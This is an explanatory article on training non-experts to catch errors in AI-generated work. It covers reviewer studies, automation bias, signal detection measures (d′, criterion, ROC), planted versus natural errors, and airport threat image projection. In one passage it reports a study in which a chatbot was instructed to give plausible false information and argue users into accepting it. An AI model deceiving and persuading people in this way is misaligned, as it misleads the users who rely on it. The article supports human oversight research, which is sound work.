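# Training non-experts to catch errors in AI-generated work

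## What does it take to catch an error in AI-generated work?

A non-expert, or novice, is a reviewer who lacks the training or experience to produce the work under review to a professional standard, such as a sales manager reading a statistical analysis or a patient reading a chatbot's account of a disease. Generative AI systems like ChatGPT have made these reviewers common. They produce charts, programs and reports for anyone who types a request, and that person is often the only one who looks at the result before somebody uses it. Catching an error takes several separate steps, and a reviewer can succeed at one and fail at the next, so whether a given kind of training helps depends on which step it improves.

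In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design each do three tasks with ChatGPT, for 60 sessions in all. Two participants, P11 and P16, got line charts of film budgets and takings over the years that were almost identical in design but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one session and added them up in the other, without pointing out the choice. Averages and totals can show different trends when the number of films changes from year to year.

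To catch this, a reviewer has to suspect that something may be wrong. P11 had doubts and told the researchers, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs." P16 was among those who assumed the output was reliable or left the checking to ChatGPT.

The reviewer then has to check, which here could mean asking how ChatGPT worked out the yearly figures. Eight of the 20 participants voiced some distrust, but Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to verify data in the 60 sessions, none of them by P11 or P16.

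A check is useful only if it leads the reviewer to say what is wrong and where. To do that, participant P11 would have needed to know that a yearly figure can be a mean or a sum and that the choice matters. Participants tended to call a chart clear if they could read its labels, even when its axis was cut short or its colours were misleading. One participant described charts as "very understandable" even though they had an average of 2.4 design flaws each.

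The last step is to act on the finding by correcting the work, sending it back or refusing to use it. Some participants saw that a chart was too cluttered to read and tried to have ChatGPT tidy it, but 11 of their 16 attempts failed. P9 asked for one adjustment and said that it "completely wrecked the entire chart".

### Failing at each step

Twenty people is a small sample, but larger and quite different studies show breakdowns at the same points, the first of which is suspicion. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, a much more favorable picture than Lee and colleagues got by watching people. And 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, a habit Kelley and colleagues consider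 dangerous because it lets through the errors that are hard to spot.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they are warned to expect them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to list the shortcomings of eight AI-written analyses of sales data. They told the participants at every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. The participants were better at seeing a wrong step than a missing one. In one task, the AI had to find the best price for a television between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, the AI had to work out how to maximise sales, but it tried factors such as advertising spending only within the range of their past values. Nobody noticed, although it takes no knowledge of statistics to think of spending more on advertising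 than before.

Participants there had trouble locating the fault, and the layout made some difference. When Virk and Liu showed new participants the AI's method in separate steps, 8 of 9 noticed the single-price flaw. When they also listed alternative methods beside each step, only 4 of 9 did. The groups were so small that these figures are hints at most.

Checking can also go wrong because the reviewer consults the wrong source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and defend it. In a task about surviving on the moon, a group of nine participants paused, doubted the chatbot and asked it follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Then they accepted its answer. One participant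 described arguing with it and ended, "it convinced me". A search engine was available next to the chat window. The 15-minute limit may have discouraged participants from using it, and a chatbot that wasn't instructed to defend false answers might have given way, but relying on a chatbot to check its own claims is a general mistake.

Help with checking can do harm in the same way. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people verifying AI-generated answers: the whole source document, passages a search program had picked from it, and a language model's explanation. The passages and explanations both saved time, but the explanations also led people to rely more on the answers and so miss more of the wrong ones.

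As for acting on errors, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures in company reports. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark them. The experiment doesn't show whether they saw the errors and let them pass or stopped looking for them. Training may therefore make people better at spotting errors and still achieve little in a workplace where every reported error makes work for the person who reports it.

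### Why AI output is hard for novices

Errors in AI-generated work are hard to catch partly because the writing is fluent. Readers who don't know a subject judge quality by signs such as clear structure, confident wording and references, and language models produce these whether or not the content is right. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about things that do not exist. When asked about an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, Google's Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited respectable sources on related topics. Even the academic researchers who evaluated the answers in this small study accepted more well-formed wrong ones as the tasks grew denser.

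AI output is also usually right, so people learn to stop checking it. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I hardly ever check," because the results were "usually pretty accurate". Others had checked at first and then lost the habit. Checking is less rewarding when prevalence, the share of items under review that are faulty, is low. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of correct ones. If 50 of 100 items are faulty, 40 of the reviewer's 45 flags are right. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, only 16 of 114 flags are right. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have fewer errors to catch, but more of their flags are false alarms, which makes the job more discouraging.

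AI errors may not follow the same pattern as a careless person's. A colleague who gets the hard parts of a report right will seldom botch the easy ones, and a reader can use that to decide where to look. AI systems have what researchers call a jagged frontier: they fail at some things that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this. Each of 577 adults saw an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw it fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw it fail on hard ones (25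 cents), which suggests that people took little or no account of where the tool failed. The experiment measured their willingness to use the tool, not their skill at finding its errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. Measuring the bias takes care, because a person who agrees with a wrong answer may already have believed it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer.

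Some people are less prone to automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy identified aircraft with AI advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. The cadets were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice, however.

It is still unclear how general the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The survey's explanation is that such workers have no incentive to review properly. That may be part of it, but Beck and colleagues paid some of their participants for accuracy and found no consistent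 effect. Lack of subject knowledge seems at least as likely an explanation as lack of effort, and it is the one relevant to novices.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

If detection has several steps, a study that records only the final decision cannot show which steps an intervention improved. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes this criticism of existing research. It reviews 18 studies to understand chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service assistant or an employer's knowledge tool. Most of the studies come from neighbouring settings because direct studies are rare. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect one's decision). It also distinguishes attempted from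 successful verification. In terms of the steps above, scepticism is suspecting, attempted verification is checking, successful verification includes locating the fault, and reliance shows whether the person acted.

According to the review's table, all 18 studies examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning or a label fails to change decisions, researchers can rarely tell why. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not change the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues call that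 evidence promising but limited.

### Kinds of training and how to test them

None of this says that novices cannot learn. Virk and Liu treated their participants' abilities as fixed and left the building of skill to later research. Four kinds of training try to build it:

- Practice on planted errors has people review work that contains deliberate mistakes, usually with feedback on what they missed.
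- Review checklists give them a fixed set of points to examine in every item.
- Courses in critical evaluation teach general habits, such as tracing a claim to an independent source.
- Examples of failed AI output show them how such systems go wrong, so that they know a similar failure when they meet it.

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into work to test whether a reviewer finds it. A natural error is one that the AI system made itself. Reviewers ultimately need to catch natural errors, but someone competent has to find these errors before anyone can score a reviewer. Lee and colleagues needed three trained coders to go through 178 charts. Planting errors saves that labour but makes the test somewhat less realistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted falsehoods do not fully capture how chatbots err unprompted.

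Whichever errors it uses, a trial of training needs five things before a better score means much.

1. An untrained comparison group has to take the same tests. People get better at a test by taking it, and a later set of items may just be easier.
2. The test items must be new. Otherwise a trainee can score well by remembering the answers. Some of them should also contain kinds of error that the training left out, to measure transfer, which is improvement on kinds of error or task that people did not practise.
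3. Correct items have to stand among the faulty ones. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, and only correct items reveal the difference between sensitivity (telling faulty work from sound work) and response bias (readiness to flag anything at all). Beck and colleagues counted needless corrections as well as missed errors for this reason.
4. A second test should follow after a delay of weeks or months. It measures durability, or how much of the gain remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a general lack of long-term evidence on how people work with AI.
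5. Experts should review the same items. A rise in the share of errors found from 30% to 45% means one thing if experts find 50% and another if they find 95%. Their score needs measuring too, since even experienced data analysts, as Lee and colleagues note from earlier research, have trouble verifying what an AI system has done.

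## How can better detection be told apart from greater suspicion?

Suppose a company trains its staff to review AI-written reports, and the share of errors they catch rises from 40% to 60%. The staff may have become better at recognising errors, or they may just be flagging more of everything. Either change would raise the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags. To tell these explanations apart, a tester also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that a reviewer flags, and a way to combine the two rates.

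Signal detection theory provides a way to tell better detection from greater suspicion. Radar researchers developed it in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to notice inaccurate or unfair AI output.

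### Sensitivity and response bias

Flagging a faulty item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a correct item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough, because they determine the other two. For example, a reviewer with a hit rate of 40% has a miss rate of 60%.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more of it on average, but the amount varies among both faulty and correct items, so some correct items look worse than some faulty ones. On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for faulty items further to the right. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags every item beyond it. The hit rate is the share of faulty items beyond the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items beyond it.

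Training can move the curves apart, which makes the reviewer better at telling faulty work from sound work. It can also move the threshold to the left, so that the reviewer flags more of everything. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the distance between the two curves, and the criterion, c, measures where the threshold is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

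The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer flags faulty and correct items equally often. A c of 0 means that the threshold is halfway between the curves. The value of c is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to flag items and negative for those who flag them readily.

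Anderson's teaching example is an invented test in which two people listen for faint voices in radio noise. A spiritualist hears the voice in 92% of the clips that contain one, and a sceptic in only 58%. But the spiritualist also hears voices in 48% of the clips that are pure noise, against 9% for the sceptic. Their d′ is almost the same, at 1.46 for the spiritualist and 1.54 for the sceptic, but their c differs, at −0.68 and 0.57 respectively.

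A reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate describe performance at one threshold. Moving the threshold from flagging nothing to flagging everything gives a series of these pairs. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

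Testers can draw this curve if they ask for ratings instead of a yes or no. On a five-point scale of suspicion, they first count only the 5s as flags, then the 4s and 5s, and so on, and each count gives one point on the curve. Comparing average ratings is a poor substitute, because the result depends on how raters use the scale. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled raters of equal ability who used a seven-point scale in different ways. The gap between the average ratings for true and false items was 1.00 for raters who used the whole scale and 2.18 for raters who mostly used its ends. The area under the curve varied by only 0.019 across the cases they modelled. They were addressing research on misinformation games, where researchers disagree about whether players learn to recognise false news or only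 to doubt all news.

### Two courses with the same hit rate

The company's 60% could have come from either of two courses. The numbers here are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After course A | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| After course B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Course A made people more suspicious but no better at detecting errors. Their sensitivity, d′, was −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 before the course and 0.25 − (−0.77) = 1.02 after it, while c, their threshold for flagging an error, fell. Course B raised d′ by half a standard deviation. If the two bell curves are equally wide, this increased the area under the ROC curve from 0.77 to 0.86.

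After course B, c also fell, although those trainees flagged no more of the correct items than before. It fell because c is measured from the halfway point between the curves, which shifts when the curves move apart. A lower c alone is therefore poor evidence that people have become more suspicious.

Suspicion has some value. If 5 of every 100 reports are faulty, the staff catch 2 of them before training and wrongly flag 9 or 10 sound ones. After either course they catch 3, but false flags stay the same with course B and rise to about 21 with course A. Course A thus adds about 11 false alarms for one extra catch, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for internal memos. A manager who wants that trade-off may not need a course, since telling people to flag more can have the same effect.

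How the AI system presents its output can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a system's recommendation can change how much evidence analysts want before they decide. A trial should therefore show trained and untrained reviewers the work in the same format.

### What experts caught in an AI judge's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports enough data to calculate these measures for people reviewing AI output. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a reason for each score. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. Then they saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

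The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. For the analysis, they kept 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could check from the video alone. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

If the two lowest agreement ratings count as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. That makes d′ about 1.1 and c about 0.7, so the experts had moderate sensitivity and were reluctant to flag. Dong and colleagues used the full range of ratings to calculate an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d′ of 1.1 would predict.

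If experts with these rates reviewed 100 outputs, 5 of them faulty, they would catch about 2 (44% of 5) and wrongly flag 9 or 10 (10% of 95). Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The experiment doesn't show this problem because about a quarter of the scores analyzed were planted errors. The experts may catch even fewer than two, since baggage screeners flag less often when targets are rare.

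Automated checkers have the same difficulty. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested language models on finding errors in medical physics calculations, half of which contained errors. If 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of those flagged by each of seven models would contain an error.

The experts' hit rate also rose with the size of the error. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. With false alarms at 10% throughout, d′ would be about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4. So d′ depends on the errors as well as the reviewer, and a trainer can raise it by planting errors that are easier to spot. It is therefore unsafe to compare d′ values from trials that used different material.

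Experts in general could do better than these figures. These experts' first scores agreed only moderately, and a wrong score is hard to spot when the right one is partly a matter of opinion. The experts also didn't know every subject. One video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all 12 accepted it as essentially correct in the first round, although EduPanel flagged it. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

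Dong and colleagues also found that the experts seldom revised their own scores. They did so in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those with a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can notice an error without acting on it. That interpretation is doubtful here, because an expert who rejects a wrong AI score has no reason to change their own.

### When d′ gives the wrong answer

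The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The curve for faulty items may well be wider, because some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. If so, d′ changes when only the threshold moves, although it should stay the same.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this on 31 certified airport screeners, who each looked at X-ray images of 128 bags. Half the bags contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. For half of the test, the screeners decided as they would at work. For the other half, the researchers told them to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The screeners received no training in between, so their skill should have stayed the same.

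Ten screeners barely changed how often they flagged bags, and the researchers left them out. Among the other 21, the hit rate for items they knew from earlier training rose from 79% to 90%, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%, and d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. For unfamiliar items, the hit rate rose from 58% to 71% and d′ fell from 1.63 to 1.27. These professionals spent longer on each image, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often as before. It is therefore hard to believe that, as the lower d′ would imply, an instruction to be more careful made them worse at their job.

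There is a version of d′ for curves of unequal width:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the correct curve divided by the width of the faulty one, and when s is 1 the result is d′. With s at 0.6, a value that Sterchi and colleagues took from earlier studies, sensitivity no longer changed significantly, going from 2.03 to 2.08 for familiar items and from 1.28 to 1.19 for unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, and the researchers used the ratings to estimate s, which averaged 0.54.

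In a trial of training, a steady d′ can therefore hide a real improvement. In course A, hits rose from 40% to 60% and false alarms from 10% to 22%. If s is 1, greater suspicion alone explains both increases. If s is 0.5, greater suspicion alone would have raised the hit rate only to about 50% by the time false alarms reached 22%, so some of the trainees' gain was skill, and dₐ rises from 0.49 to 0.81. A course that merely makes people flag less could also raise their d′ without teaching them anything.

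Sterchi and colleagues recommend starting with the hit and false-alarm rates. If hits go up and false alarms do not, detection has improved, and no formula is needed. If both rates move in the same direction, the researchers advise calculating sensitivity twice, with s at 1 and at 0.5, to see whether the conclusion holds at both ends of the plausible range. Another option is to collect confidence ratings and measure the area under the ROC curve directly, which requires no assumption about the curve's shape but may take many items.

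They limit this advice to baggage X-rays and expect s to be closer to 1 when the task is very hard or the screener is inexperienced. Novices reviewing AI output may often be in that position. But the catch rates in EduPanel varied a lot with the size of the error, so it isn't safe to assume equal curves for AI output either.

Short tests also give a lower d′ for the same perfect performance. A reviewer who flags none of the correct items has a false-alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. Sterchi and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a flag and one item to the counts. With it, flagging none of 10 correct items counts as a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and flagging none of 100 counts as 0.5%.

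### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Even a well-measured d′ applies only to the kind of error in the test, and most tests use planted errors. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and natural errors, though with automated checks instead of human reviewers. In the system they studied, a language model turns a plain-English question into a database query in SQL and then writes up the result. The checks score each answer, and the system withholds those that score too low.

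The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checks stopped every answer that used a non-existent table, joined tables on mismatched columns, treated a placeholder code as a real value or quoted a number not in the data. They stopped 70% to 90% of the answers with subtler errors, such as a date range shifted by a year or a total instead of an average.

The checks stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. They also stopped 35.7% of the correct ones, so their d′ for natural errors was about 0.2. Among the planted errors, they caught missing rows or columns least often. They stopped 70% of the answers that lacked some of the requested rows or columns and 33% of the same answers before the tampering, so d′ was about 1.0. On a second set of questions, with natural errors only, they stopped 54.8% of wrong answers and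 49.0% of correct ones.

One weakness is that another language model decided which of the natural answers were wrong. Mislabelled answers would make natural errors look harder to detect than they are. Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of that labeller, and about a tenth of the labels changed, but the area under the ROC curve was almost the same with both sets of labels (0.62 and 0.63).

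The gap more likely arose because the designers built the checks around a list of expected errors, and the planted errors came from the same list. The model's own errors tended to be valid queries that answered a slightly different question. Venkat and Anjali give the example of counting the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. A sensible query on the location column returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The averaged and summed film charts in Lee and colleagues' study were similar.

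The percentages do not carry over to human reviewers, because an automated check finds only the fault it was written to find, whereas a person looking for a wrong date may also notice that a total is absurd. But the problem with the list still applies if a trainer draws up a list of errors, teaches people to find them and then tests them on more errors from the list. Their scores will probably overstate how many natural errors they would catch.

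Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI systems for reviewing scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into the text. *DataTrace* (2026), which tested AI agents on finding the causes of faults in data systems, found the opposite for two of three models. The strongest model named the right cause in 70% of its attempts on real incidents and 43% on planted faults. But the two sets had few types of fault in common, and there were only ten real incidents.

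The three models did rank in the same order on both sets. If that also held for people, a test with planted errors could show which of two courses is better, even if it could not predict how many natural errors the trainees would catch. But three models are very weak evidence for this, and the test would not compare the courses reliably if one of them taught the specific errors in the test.

Testers can make planted errors more realistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spread 12 errors per scientific paper across three copies, so that no copy was unnaturally full of them, and graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Each paper also had a clean copy to measure false alarms. Testers also need to match the wording of an inserted passage to the text around it, because a reviewer could otherwise notice the mismatch without understanding the error. A better test would also include natural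 errors that experts had already found, and would report the hit rate for those separately.

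## What happens when errors are planted in people's daily work?

Planted errors can be a permanent part of a job as well as a test. For more than twenty years, airports have added pictures of fake guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images that security screeners inspect on duty. This is called threat image projection (TIP). Many companies do something similar with phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. They send fake ones to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

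Either method could be adapted for people who review AI output. Training has helped screeners a great deal but email users hardly at all. But the best evidence for screeners comes from separate computer lessons, and much less is known about the effect of the fake threats planted in their daily work.

### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from 728 screeners at a European airport. The system there worked as follows:

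1. The airport kept a library of about 1,000 X-ray pictures of prohibited items for each type of machine. Each item appeared in four pictures, taken from different angles.
2. When a passenger's bag went through the machine, the system sometimes merged one of these pictures into the image of the bag, at a random position. It did this with 2.9% of bags.
3. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again without it, since the real contents still needed checking. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.
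4. If the screener let a bag with a fake threat through, the system recorded a miss.

Airports and authorities use these records to calculate each screener's hit rate, often over six months. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum need extra training, and at many airports they also have to pass a test before they can go back to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

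A score with such consequences has to be dependable, but luck affects it because some screeners get easier pictures than others. Buser and colleagues split each screener's results into random halves and compared them. They needed roughly 100 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. To reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score affects someone's job, they needed 214 on average.

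The average screener saw 345 fake threats in half a year, so the airport could usually meet that standard. Most people who review AI output would see too few planted errors to meet it. Someone who reads 20 AI-written reports a week, with errors planted in 3% of them, would need more than three years to see 100. An employer who wanted to judge individual reviewers would have to plant many more errors or give them a separate test.

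Auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through the airport checkpoint in 1,184 covert tests, and screeners caught them 79% of the time. Screeners whose hit rate on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the smuggled items. Scores on fake threats are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

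The fake threats may be easier partly because many of them look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed an object in an impossible position, such as a bomb that cut through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would leave it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the system had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had put the threat inside a bag or suitcase.

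A screener can learn to spot these flaws without getting any better at spotting bombs. Planting errors in reports would bring another problem. A fake gun exists only on the screen and disappears when the screener flags it, but an error planted in a real report stays there until somebody takes it out, so the employer needs a dependable way to remove any that reviewers miss.

None of this shows that threat projection makes screeners better. The average hit rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose to around 90% over the four years, but they could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, so many stayed in use for a long time. Screeners may also have become readier to flag bags, but there was no usable false-alarm rate to check this because the system counted all rejected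 bags together, including those that broke the rules on liquids. There was also no comparison group without fake threats.

### Why people miss rare targets

Besides measurement, threat projection is meant to make threats less rare. People miss a larger share of targets when few of the things they inspect contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

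There are several possible reasons. People who seldom find anything may stop looking sooner, or want more evidence before they call something a target. They may also look in less useful places because they don't have the target's appearance in mind.

In signal detection terms, most of the evidence points to a change in c, the threshold for flagging. When targets become rare, false alarms usually fall along with hits, as they would if people had raised their threshold. Some experiments have also found changes in d′, so the question is not fully settled. The measured c can also rise because people stop looking early. They then see fewer targets and fewer harmless objects that they could mistake for one, so both rates fall even if they judge each object by the same standard as before.

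Becker and colleagues list many failed attempts to reduce the effect. Researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, split the image in two and filmed them as they worked. One method did remove the effect by making people pick the object that most resembled the target in every image, even when there was no target. But that amounts to a false alarm on every harmless bag. The effect came back when a later experiment let people add that the object they had picked was not a target.

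A more practical method was to interrupt the search with a batch of images that often contained targets, and to tell people after each image whether they had been right. Becker and colleagues tested a version closer to threat projection, scattering the extra images through the work.

### What probe trials can and cannot do

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Each student did one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra displays added. For half of the students, the extra displays came as a batch in the middle. For the others, they came one at a time at random points, and all of them contained a T. The researchers call these scattered displays probes. After each extra display, the students saw whether there had been a T and where it was.

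Scattering the extra displays and giving them in a batch each raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For an employer, scattering has the advantage of not taking people away from their work.

The next experiment tested whether the benefit extended to other targets. 160 students looked for both a T and an O, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary displays. The share of probes that contained each letter varied. When all the probes contained one letter, students became much better at finding it, by about 0.8 standard deviations, but no better at finding the other. When a letter appeared in only 20% of the probes, students became slightly better at finding it, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

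A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, suggested why. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students did not search more thoroughly. In displays without a target, they looked at about 17 of the 24 objects with or without probes. The probes changed the order in which students looked at objects. If most probes had contained an O, they looked first at round shapes. With probes, students were more likely to look at the target, but no better at recognising it when they did.

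Feedback may have helped, but students could improve without it. In the fourth experiment, 81 students searched for the same two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the probes. The hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. It rose significantly even among students who received no feedback, which suggests that seeing the target more often was enough. The hit rate for the less common letter rose only among students who received feedback, and only slightly.

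Students in the feedback group also had a higher overall hit rate, at 75.1% compared with 68.0%. Becker and colleagues treat this as a reason to give feedback, but it is a weak one because those averages include the block without probes, in which nobody received feedback. The students in the feedback group may simply have been better at the task.

The evidence that probes improved sensitivity is also weaker than it looks. Becker and colleagues suggest that they did, because hits rose and false alarms did not, but false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. In the fourth experiment, the overall hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If false alarms had risen from 1% to about 1.5%, greater readiness to flag would explain the whole gain. Over the 120 displays with no target, that rise would be less than one extra false alarm per student, which would be easy to miss. The eye tracking is better evidence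 of a real improvement, though only for the targets in the probes.

The experiments also used far more probes than an airport does. In the first one, scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. With threat projection at 2.9%, targets at an airport are still rarer than the 10% the students saw without probes. Each experiment took place in a single session, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last after the probes stopped. But Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which airports with threat projection detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging.

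The result with two letters matters most for AI output. If an employer planted only wrong dates in AI-written reports, reviewers would probably find more wrong dates, but these experiments give no reason to expect that they would find more missing steps or invented sources.

### What screeners learn in computer lessons

Besides seeing fake threats at work, many screeners take computer-based training. In X-Ray Tutor, the best-studied program, screeners view one bag at a time and decide whether it is safe. The program then gives the answer and points out any threat. It starts with threats shown from an easy angle, then rotates them, covers them with other objects and puts them in fuller bags as the screener improves. It also keeps combining threats with different bags so that screeners can't memorise the images.

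Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, compared 98 working screeners who had trained with the program for six months to 95 who had not. Both groups took a 256-image test that showed every bag once with a threat and once without. The trained group had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, which indicates better detection. The difference was largest for home-made bombs, which few people have ever seen. The hit rate for knives did not differ significantly between the groups.

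Screeners in that comparison weren't tested before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trials with two other groups of screeners, 209 at one mid-size European airport and 163 at another, did test them beforehand. Screeners who used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week had a much higher d′ after three months, or a little over four hours of training. The airports kept the d′ values secret, but the gains were large compared with the spread between screeners. For threats that were in the program, the gains were 1.2 standard deviations at one airport and 1.8 at the other.

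These trials also tested transfer to threats that were not in the program but had a similar shape to ones that were. The gains were 0.9 and 1.2 standard deviations. This is good evidence of transfer to similar objects, but little evidence of transfer to a bomb of an entirely new design. At the first airport, detection of knives had barely improved after three months.

Time spent on training did not guarantee an improvement. According to their employers, the comparison groups at both airports also trained for 20 minutes a week, but their programs had fewer pictures and did not adapt to the user. These programs had no effect on d′ at one airport and a small effect at the other.

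Threat projection is unlikely to have produced these gains, because the groups at each airport did the same job but had different training programs. Detection also improved strongly with X-Ray Tutor training among 5,717 screeners who took a yearly test over four years, and their country was not using threat projection when those four years began.

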